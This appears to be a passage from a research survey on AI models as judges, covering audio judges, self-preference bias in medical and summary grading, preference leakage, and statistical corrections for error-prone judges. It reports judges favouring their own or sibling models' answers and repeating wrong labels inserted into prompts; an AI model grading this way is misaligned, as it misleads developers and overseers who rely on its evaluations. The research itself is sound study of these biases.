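Some high scores for audio judges depend mostly on the words spoken. Manakul and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4o Audio's ranking of chatbots and people's ranking. But the people had voted on written answers, which the researchers then converted to speech, so the judge could do well by following the content. Such votes may also be a poor guide to what listeners want. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people's preferences between spoken answers agreed with preferences between the same answers in writing at close to chance level.

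*Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested which faults judges can detect in synthetic speech by adding them deliberately. Three linguists labelled the clips for ten qualities. For each quality, half the clips had the corresponding fault. The table shows Kendall correlations with the linguists' labels for five of the ten qualities. Gemini was asked only how natural each clip was, with or without a transcript.

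| Fault | NISQA | UTMOSv2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, transcript | Gemini 3.5 Flash, no transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sound in a word | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| Stress on the wrong syllable | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Unsuitable speed | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Glitches and distortion | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Emotion that doesn't fit the text | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

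The two predictors responded to glitches and speed but missed mispronounced words. They receive only the audio, so they have little basis for detecting that "sib" should have been "seed".

Gemini showed nearly the opposite pattern, and it seemed to need the transcript to detect faulty words. But when the prompt described all ten qualities, its correlations without a transcript rose to 0.40 for wrong sounds and 0.44 for wrong stress, so it can evidently detect these faults from the audio if the prompt describes them. For speed, the correlation was only about 0.2, even with a separate question about it. GPT-4o Audio had similar strengths in the tests by Manakul and colleagues. With the same prompting method, it came close to people at deciding whether two pronunciations matched (66.5% against 69.5%) but not at deciding which clip was faster (55.3% against 77.8%).

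Models often misjudge a speaker's emotion when the words give no clue. Park and colleagues used recordings of actors speaking two neutral sentences in eight emotions, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash named the emotion correctly in 47% of clips and GPT-Audio in 29%. The best of the six models, Audio Flamingo 3, reached 68%. *GSRM* (2026) similarly attributes general speech models' weakness at judging naturalness to difficulty picking up fine vocal cues, not to poor reasoning.

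A model that can't reliably judge a recording by its sound may rely on whatever text comes with it. Park and colleagues added a transcript, a written description of the sound and a wrong emotion label, supposedly from a specialist classifier. Gemini's accuracy in identifying emotion fell from 47% to 10%, and GPT-Audio's fell from 29% to zero. When the label gave the wrong language instead, both stayed at 99% or higher. The researchers attribute this to the audio, but Gemini did just as well from the written material alone, since a French transcript shows that the speaker is using French. GPT-Audio doesn't accept requests without audio, so a version of GPT-4o replaced it in that test and also got every language right.

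Another of their tests avoids that problem by giving Gemini only the recording and a wrong label. Gemini never repeated a wrong language label, but it repeated a wrong emotion label in 58% to 85% of clips, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt. Developers who want an independent rating of emotion should keep other models' labels out of the judge's prompt.

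## Eight medical models grading one another

A judge may favour an answer because its own model wrote it, but this is hard to prove. A model that writes the best answers should rank them first when it judges, so how often it picks its own answers reflects both their quality and any bias. Measuring self-preference, the part that quality doesn't explain, requires an independent estimate of how good the answers are. Researchers make that estimate in different ways, which is a large part of why they disagree about how strong the bias is.

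### The claim that models recognise their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked in one prompt which was better and in another which it had written. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

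The researchers had no human ratings of these pairs, but they could compare the models' ratings with each other. If both models apply the same standard and GPT-4 rates its own summaries above GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should rate its own higher 30% of the time. For every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models that were better at recognising their summaries also preferred them more strongly. Control copies trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. The researchers take this as a sign that the link isn't a side effect of training, but they also say the correlation can't prove that recognition causes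 the preference.

The control results have another possible explanation. Both prompts show two summaries and ask for a choice between them, so a model trained to answer one question about a pair may give the same answer to any question about that pair. A copy trained to pick the longer summary might pick it both as the better one and as its own. Its two scores would rise and fall together even if it couldn't recognise its own writing.

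In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. Author labels also swayed the judges of Queneau's styles, but in practice most judges don't see authors' names.

### 620 clinical questions and eight judges

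Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used current models and a measure that separates bias from merit more carefully. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, each answered the same 620 clinical questions, which US physicians had submitted through the OpenEvidence platform. All eight models then judged the answers. Each judge saw the eight answers to a question in random order, without the models' names. It scored each answer on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked the answers from first to eighth with no ties.

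The main measure keeps the answer the same and changes the judge:

rank gap = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Suppose the other judges rank an answer 3rd, 4th, 4th, 5th, 5th, 6th and 8th, which averages 5, and the model that wrote it ranks it 2nd. The gap is 5 − 2 = 3 places. Quality alone doesn't create a gap, because the other judges should also rank a good answer highly.

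The average gap was 1.22 places, and all eight models had a positive one. The table also gives the own-answer win rate, which is how often a judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's. The published win rates and gaps imply the ranks in the first two columns. (Small mismatches come from rounding.)

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Gap | Own-answer win rate |
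|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest win rate, and the other judges also ranked its answers first, so most of its wins were probably deserved. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, but the other judges ranked them in the middle.

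However, the rank a model gets from the other judges limits how large its gap can be. They gave Opus an average rank of 2.0, so it could gain at most one place, and it gained 0.97. Its smaller gap therefore doesn't show that its self-preference is weaker than that of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had room to gain about three places.

Scores and ranks gave different pictures of how GPT-5.6 Terra judged its own answers. It scored them 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of the competition. It must have scored the other answers even lower, so its low scores for itself don't show modesty. Ranks aren't affected by how harsh a judge is, because every judge has to fill the same eight places.

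When the researchers removed the five criteria on a sample of 100 questions, the average gap was almost unchanged at 1.26. When they added the names of the answers' authors on 200 questions, it fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. The gap was positive in every medical specialty.

The gap was smaller in conversations. The same eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations and then ranked one another's transcripts. The gap averaged 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own transcripts higher than the other judges did at every length, even though their overall rank fell from first after two turns to last after eight.

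### What only physicians could settle

The formula treats the seven other judges as the standard, but nobody has checked whether they are right. Ansari and colleagues planned a blind review by physicians but had not finished it when they published. Without that review, a gap shows that a model and its competitors disagree about the model's answers, but not which side is mistaken.

Comparing judges' grades for the same answer rules out differences in quality, but not differences in standards. Suppose that OpenAI's models consider warnings about rare side effects essential, while other models see them as clutter. OpenAI's models would include more of these warnings in their answers and, as judges, give more credit for them. They would rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but they would also rank anyone else's answers with such warnings higher. Physicians might agree with either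 side. If physicians also ranked Sol's answers close to 2nd place, the other judges would look too harsh.

The standard also contains some self-preference, because each judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. If all eight judges did this equally, about an eighth of the average gap would come from the other judges' bias rather than the model's own.

Random errors could explain part of the result for the weakest models. A judge that ranks partly at random puts every answer closer to the middle rank, 4.5. The other judges ranked the Qwen models' answers close to 7th, so an inconsistent Qwen judge would rank them higher without favouring itself. Random errors can't explain the gaps for Opus, Terra or Gemini 3.7 Flash, because they would have moved those models' answers down.

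### A judge's own mistakes and other models' mistakes

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, kept the judge the same and changed the answer's author. They measured how strongly the judge voted for its own answer when that answer was wrong or worse than a competitor's. Many earlier studies counted such votes as self-preference, but a model that gets a question wrong often can't tell which answer is right, so it may vote for any model's wrong answer.

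The researchers therefore replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same competitor. Self-preference is the difference:

excess = vote for its own worse answer − vote for another model's worse answer

Each vote is the probability the judge assigns to that answer, averaged over both orders. The table shows a few of the 54 combinations of judge and task. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

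| Judge | Task | Own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured self-preference as a model's win rate by its own judgments minus its win rate according to three outside models. By that measure, Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points and the 14-billion-parameter version by only 2.1, and they concluded that larger models are less biased. But a judge that guesses picks its own answers about half the time, however bad they are, so a very weak model will seem to have a large bias. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, the measured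 bias of Qwen2.5-0.5B falls to zero.

The larger models, by contrast, often keep part of their bias. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers on MMLU much more often than for other models' wrong answers, and guessing can't explain that.

The paper is inconsistent about how much of the bias disappears overall. The abstract seems to mean that the results that survive the control cover 89.6% of measured self-preference, while the body attributes 89.6% of it to the judges' uncertainty. The published results support the body's version, in which 89.6% is the share that disappears, because the percentage drop averages 89.6% over the 50 combinations other than the news summaries.

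Over the same 50 combinations, judges gave their own worse answers about 39% of the vote on average, compared with about 34% for other models' worse answers. The difference was statistically significant in 28 of all 54 combinations, so self-preference is still present but much smaller than earlier figures suggested.

On the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, the effect reversed, and both GPT judges favoured other models' worse summaries over their own. The control may be unfair here because GPT-4's summaries were compared with those of newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Both summaries had lost to the same competitor, but one may have lost by a much wider margin. The researchers acknowledge that their matching can't rule this out, although their results changed little when they matched models by overall accuracy on the tasks with checkable answers.

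These findings don't overturn Ansari and colleagues' result. Sol's gap of nearly three places is far too large to come from random errors on answers that others ranked near the middle. But the medical study didn't test how each judge treats other models' answers of the same quality as its own, so its results don't show how much of the remaining gap depends on authorship.

### Equally good answers

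A third approach is to compare only answers of similar quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders, and a win counted only if the same answer won both times. A model's bias toward its own answers is the rate at which its own answer won, minus the rate at which a given answer won when other models had written both.

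Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%. Eight models clearly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no significant bias.

This result looks very different from that of the medical study, where all eight models favoured their own answers. The two studies used different models, questions and standards. Here, a negative score means that a model rates its own answers lower than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do. If those two overrate Claude's answers, Claude will appear biased against itself.

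The matching of answers by quality is also imprecise. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference allowed between "equal" answers. When three experts grouped answers by quality, their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't seem to remove general preferences for a certain style, although Yang and colleagues say it removes those too. Their baseline includes every pair twice, counting each answer's wins in turn. Any preference for a style cancels out within it, leaving half the share of pairs on which the judge gives a consistent verdict. A model that writes lists and favors lists in any model's answers would still get a positive score.

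Human work would give a firmer comparison. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a model preferred its own output on such a task to an employee's better work, quality couldn't explain the preference. The model might still be favouring AI output in general rather than its own, though, since judges also tend to favour AI-written stories by other models.

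### Why would a judge favour its own answers?

Recognition alone doesn't explain the medical results well. If judges favoured answers because they recognised who had written them, adding the names should have increased the gap, but it shrank slightly. The judges may already have recognised their own answers, in which case the names added no information. Seeing the names may also have led them to grade in a way that looked fair. Ansari and colleagues didn't swap the names, which would have separated the effect of a name from the effect of the text.

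The two models from each company offer a better clue. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher, on average, than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say that this can't show whether a model favours its sibling, because the figure includes each model's verdict on itself. But it can be combined with the average gap of 1.22. Let a be the number of places by which a model ranks its own answer higher than other families' judges do, and b the same for its sibling's verdict on that answer. If both published averages give every judge and answer equal weight, then

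a − b/7 = 1.22

(a + b) / 2 = 1.27

The solution is a = 1.39 and b = 1.16, so on average a sibling favoured an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it did. Most of what the study calls self-preference would then be a preference for the model's family, which suggests that it comes from something related models share, such as wording, beliefs or standards. The averages could still hide large differences between families.

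*Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a study by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), who found that judges score predictable text higher than people do, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually among the easiest for it to predict, so self-preference could be a by-product of this tendency.

The paper's own experiment makes it less certain that familiarity explains the verdicts. Training made two model families' stories more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. If familiarity drove the verdicts, the preference for predictable stories should have grown too, but the data are consistent with an increase of at most about 2.7 percentage points on a typical pair. However, each model judged only the other family's stories, so the experiment didn't test self-preference directly. A preference for familiar text could also exist before this training, and one of the two raw models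 did show a slight one.

Chen and colleagues tested style more directly by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. Llama 3.1 8B then overrated itself by 7.2 percentage points, down from 18.7, and the 70B version by 1.4, down from 3.3. Wording probably plays some part, but DeepSeek may also have improved the weaker model's answers. That would make a judge that was partly guessing look less biased, because the true win rate would move closer to 50%.

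A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* suggests a simpler reason why a judge might favour its own answers. To grade an answer, the judge implicitly answers the question itself and compares the two. Because the same model tends to reach the same conclusion twice, it will tend to approve its own answer even without recognising it.

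Roytburg and colleagues' data can be used to test this idea. In one check, they used only replacement answers that reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own. If shared beliefs fully explained the excess, it should disappear in this check. It was at or below zero for eight of the 11 judges, but it was still about 13 points for Llama 3.3 70B, about 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and about 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. For these three, something in the reasoning or wording must also have mattered.

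Models from one company are often trained on similar examples and human preferences, so they may learn similar standards. Chen and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. This makes sense if the models had disagreed partly because they had learned different standards.

Training data can also connect models from different companies. Developers often train a new model on answers that an older, stronger one wrote. If the older model then acts as the judge, it may favour the new model because the new model has learned its habits, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call preference leakage. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* summarises their work as showing that judges favour models related to them by training data or lineage. Preference leakage is harder to guard against than ordinary self-preference because the models' names don't reveal the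 connection, and developers don't always publish where their training data came from.

### Do rubrics help?

Rubrics divide a verdict into narrower questions, which should leave less room for a judge's overall liking of an answer to affect the grade. But according to Ansari and colleagues, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference persists even when a rubric consists of objective yes-or-no criteria. A judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion, and it can resolve doubtful cases in favor of its own answer.

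Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference, but their evidence is weak. The judges scored the answers on five criteria, but the prompt told them that the ranking did not have to follow the scores. Comparing this prompt with one that lists no criteria therefore doesn't test whether a rubric that determines the ranking would control self-preference.

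Yang and colleagues tried a stricter version on four models with strong self-preference. The judge compared each pair of answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won at least three of the five comparisons won overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, mostly because LongCat's fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly, and Roytburg and colleagues also found its effects inconsistent.

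### What a mixed panel can fix

A panel with judges from several companies limits how much any one model can raise its own rank. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the eight judges together gave them 4.3. Even so, without Sol's vote, its average rank would have been 4.7, and it would have dropped from fourth place to sixth, behind Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Using one judge from every competing family doesn't cancel out the biases, because they differ in strength. The OpenAI judges had the largest gaps in the medical study, so such a panel would still have helped OpenAI most. Ansari and colleagues note that OpenAI's models are also the most common judges in medical benchmarks, where a single judge often does all the grading.

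One correction is to ignore the grades a model gives its own answers. If other models from the same family favour an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it does, the panel should ignore their grades too. But then different judges grade different answers, and a model may gain or lose because its remaining judges happen to be lenient or harsh. It is better to use judges from families that have no model in the comparison, as Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did for their quality estimates. This is difficult when a benchmark includes models from every major developer.

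Judges from different companies may be less independent than they seem. Preference leakage can connect them to the models they grade, and they may make the same mistakes. The Decoder reports on research that measured how similar models' errors are, beyond what their accuracy would predict, and found that judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own. A panel should therefore include judges that make different mistakes, and which companies made them is only a rough guide to that.

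A panel cannot correct a preference that all its members share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another ranked about 1.3 places higher on average, after accounting for which model wrote it and where it appeared. If all the judges overvalue length, adding more like them will make the ranking more stable but not more accurate. Having physicians rank a sample of the answers could reveal the error, and could also show whether Sol or its competitors had judged Sol's answers correctly.

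## Estimating a true pass rate from a judge that makes mistakes

Judges from different companies can share a tendency to pass bad outputs. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a National University of Singapore study in which 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged all the feedback. They passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but failed less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The first figure is the judges' sensitivity, the share of good outputs they pass, and the second is their specificity, the share of bad outputs they fail.

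A judge with low specificity can still have high accuracy when most outputs are good. If 90% of the feedback is valid, a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% is right 88.9% of the time. Of the 14 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity (53.5%) but the lowest sensitivity (83.8%).

Taking a majority vote of the 14 judges cut the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback only from 17.6 to 14.8 percentage points. Failing an output whenever at least four judges objected cut it to 2.8. The lower threshold works better because it catches more of the bad outputs and still fails few good ones. If the judges' mistakes were independent, at least four would object to about 48% of the bad outputs and only 0.2% of the good ones, while a majority would object to about 1% of the bad ones. Real judges' mistakes overlap, so these percentages are only a guide.

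### Correcting the observed rate

Developers can also leave the verdicts alone and correct the total. Suppose that 60% of a model's outputs are good and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25. The judge passes 96% of the good outputs and 75% of the bad ones:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

observed = 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.876

The judge therefore reports 87.6% instead of 60%. Multiplying out the first line gives

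observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

true = (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.60

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for model judges. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

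The denominator, 0.21, is the fraction of a real difference in pass rates that shows up in the judge's scores. A model with no good outputs would score 75% and a perfect one 96%, a range of 21 points. Two models with true rates of 60% and 70% would score 87.6% and 89.7%. Dividing by 0.21 restores the 10-point difference but magnifies errors by the same factor, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of nearly five points in the corrected rate. If the judge guesses at random, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

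Raw scores can be too low as well as too high. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overrates models whose true pass rate is below 75% and underrates those above it, much as GenEval underrated the best image generators.

### What the labels cost

The correction needs the judge's error rates. To estimate them, people have to label a set of outputs that the judge also grades. The judge's estimated sensitivity is the share of outputs labeled good that it passes, and its estimated specificity is the share of those labeled bad that it fails. Sampling error in both estimates widens the interval around the corrected rate.

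The table applies Lee and colleagues' variance formula to a true rate of 60%. It assumes that people have labelled 100 good and 100 bad outputs and that the judge has graded so many others that the observed rate is practically exact.

| Method | Effect of a one-point error in the observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with sensitivity 0.96, specificity 0.25 | 4.8 points | 60% ± 20 |
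| Judge with sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 | 1.7 points | 60% ± 8 |
| Judge with sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.90 | 1.2 points | 60% ± 4 |
| No judge, 200 random outputs labelled by people | – | 60% ± 7 |

With either of the first two judges, a developer would get a better estimate by labeling 200 random outputs and ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to beat labels alone, and higher still when the true pass rate is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met this condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The small GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

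They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to a total width of 10 points, but that case is unusually easy. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of the outputs, which implies a true pass rate of zero. Because a pass rate can't be negative, the half of the interval below zero is cut off. At a true rate of 60%, 200 labels leave an interval of about 17 points.

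In their test on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average error in six chatbots' win rates close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to do much more than distinguish a strong chatbot from a weak one.

Bad outputs can also be hard to find. If only 10% of outputs are bad, people have to label about 1,000 random ones to get 100 bad ones. Labeling only the outputs that the judge failed would not help, because estimating specificity also requires the bad outputs that the judge passed.

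Choosing carefully which outputs people label can reduce the number of labels needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) scores all the outputs with other models and draws 20 random subsets. People then label the subset where the judge's correlation with those models is closest to its correlation with them on the full set. This took 32.5% fewer labels than picking outputs at random. The method estimates the judge's correlation with people, not a pass rate, and it works only to the extent that other models' scores are a reasonable substitute for human ones.

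### When the judge is more lenient to one model

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled outputs as on the outputs being graded. Suppose a developer measures the rates above on model X and reuses them for model Y. Both models have a true pass rate of 60%, but Y writes more persuasively, so the judge catches 15% of Y's bad outputs, compared with 25% of X's.

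observed for Y = 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.916

corrected for Y = (0.916 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21 = 0.79

After correction, X gets 60% and Y gets 79%, although they are equally good. Their raw scores were only four points apart, so the correction widened the unfair gap to 19 points. The error is smaller with a better judge. For example, if the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity falls from 0.8 to 0.7, Y's corrected rate is about six points too high.

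Self-preference and a bias toward a certain length or style are obvious causes of uneven leniency. Lee and colleagues suggest splitting the outputs into groups, such as short and long answers, estimating the error rates in each, correcting each group's result and averaging them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups. But every group needs its own labels, and someone has to guess which features affect the judge's errors.

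There is some evidence that a judge's error rates can carry over from some models' output to another's. In the Singapore study, AICET used people's labels for five models' feedback to estimate each judge's error rates, then predicted the share of valid feedback from another model. The largest error was 1.2 points. However, the labelling took about 200 hours and covered just six models, so each prediction could be tested on only one. All the feedback also concerned the same programs, which made the test conditions very favourable.

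### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids separate error rates. It takes the judge's average on a large set of outputs and adjusts it by the average difference between people and judge on a small random sample:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human − judge) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 87.6% of 10,000 outputs. On a further 200 outputs, people pass 118 (59%) and the judge passes 176 (88%). The judge's pass rate on this sample is 29 points higher than the people's, so the estimated true pass rate is 87.6 − 29 = 58.6%. If the sample comes from the model being graded, this adjustment also corrects for any leniency the judge shows that model, so model Y gets no unfair advantage.

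The gain over using the labels alone depends on how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with people's on individual outputs. With the Singapore rates, they barely correlate, and the estimate is slightly less precise than the plain average of the 200 labels. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative, so in theory it is never less precise than the labels alone. With the Singapore rates, this version makes the estimate from 200 labels as precise as an average of at most about 222 labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9, that number would rise to as many as about 540.

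The sample has to be random, which rules out reusing an old labelled set with a different mix of good and bad outputs. If only 40% of the outputs in the old set were good, the judge would pass 83.4% of them, the adjustment would be −43.4 points, and a model with a true rate of 60% would come out at 44.2%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 60% because it doesn't depend on the mix, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. But with fresh labels for every model, prediction-powered inference seems better, since uneven leniency is common and the sensitivity and specificity correction magnifies it.

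### Why a judge can at most halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* how far any such method can go when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Their argument has two steps. They first prove that, with a random sample of labels and yes/no verdicts, no unbiased estimate can be more precise than the refined version of prediction-powered inference. However many verdicts the judge supplies, they can multiply the value of the labels by no more than

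1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then prove that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are (and at least half the time). The factor is then at most 2, so at least half the labels are still necessary.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is also right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge fails every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are failing correct ones. It then fails 20% of the answers, and only half of those are wrong. This gives an r² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8. As both accuracies approach 100% together, the factor approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

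The benefit shrinks as models improve. With the judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, each label is as useful as 2.7 labels without the judge when the model is right 60% of the time, but only 1.6 when the model is right 90% of the time.

The limit assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. If judging is easier, for example because the judge has a reference answer, the judge may be more accurate than the model and can save more labels. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. The proof also assumes that the labelled outputs are a simple random sample. Sampling separately from different groups of outputs could save somewhat more labels, but Dorner and colleagues found that it rarely exceeded the limit for top models.

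In the paper's experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 in almost every case, including some where the judge was stronger than the model, and on MMLU it was often much lower. The exception was when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The experiments used models from 2024, but the argument depends on the gap between judge and model, so it also applies to newer judges when they grade models as new as themselves.

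Skipping the labels is worse. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge that grades yes/no questions by comparing each answer with its own. The models it grades get right every question that the judge gets right, plus some that it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so better models get lower scores and the ranking is exactly reversed. Even a judge that is right 85% of the time can misstate a model's pass rate by 15 points in either direction.

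### When graders disagree: German law exams

All these methods estimate the rate at which the human labelers would pass outputs, so they miss the true rate if the labels are wrong. Suppose 60% of outputs are good and a judge passes exactly those, but the people who check it mislabel a tenth of the good outputs and a tenth of the bad ones. They will pass 58% of the outputs. Measured against their labels, the judge will have a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.86, and the correction will change its correct 60% to 58%.

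In German law exams, the right label is often unclear. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams on the German scale of 0 to 18 points. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average. The pass mark is 4, so the choice of grader can decide whether a weak answer passes.

BenGER tests language models on written solutions to German legal cases. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the case, a reference solution and a rubric with ten criteria. Nagl and colleagues had three people grade each of 45 solutions without knowing who had written it. The judge's grades correlated with the human grades at 0.76, with a kappa of 0.60. Neither number is enough to tell whether the judge could replace a human grader, because the human graders don't agree perfectly with one another either.

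*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test designed for that question. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's scores or that person's are closer to everyone else's. Suppose three graders give a solution 6, 9 and 11 points and the judge gives it 8. The table shows the typical distance (the root mean square) of the judge and the omitted grader from the two remaining graders.

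| Grader left out | Remaining grades | Grader's distance | Judge's distance | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave 6 | 9 and 11 | 4.1 | 2.2 | Judge |
| Gave 9 | 6 and 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie |
| Gave 11 | 6 and 9 | 3.8 | 1.6 | Judge |

The researchers repeat this for every item and calculate how often the judge does at least as well as each person, and how often that person does at least as well as the judge. The judge gets a small allowance because it is much cheaper than a person. With an allowance of 0.1, a judge that does at least as well on 70% of the items can beat a person who does so on 75%, if the data are strong enough to rule out chance. The judge passes the test if it beats at least half of the people. Calderon and colleagues recommend using at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

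Two of the six judges in BenGER passed the test on solutions that people had written, some with AI help. There were at most 30 such solutions, and the five graders marked about 18 each on average. A small sample makes the test harder to pass, so the two passes deserve some weight. The other four judges may have failed only because there was too little data.

The example also shows a weakness, because the judge did well by giving a grade near the middle. When graders disagree widely, a judge could come closer to the group than most individual graders do by giving every solution a middling grade, which would be useless to the students. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) therefore advise against testing a replacement when people hardly agree, and suggest a minimum of 0.2 on a measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha.

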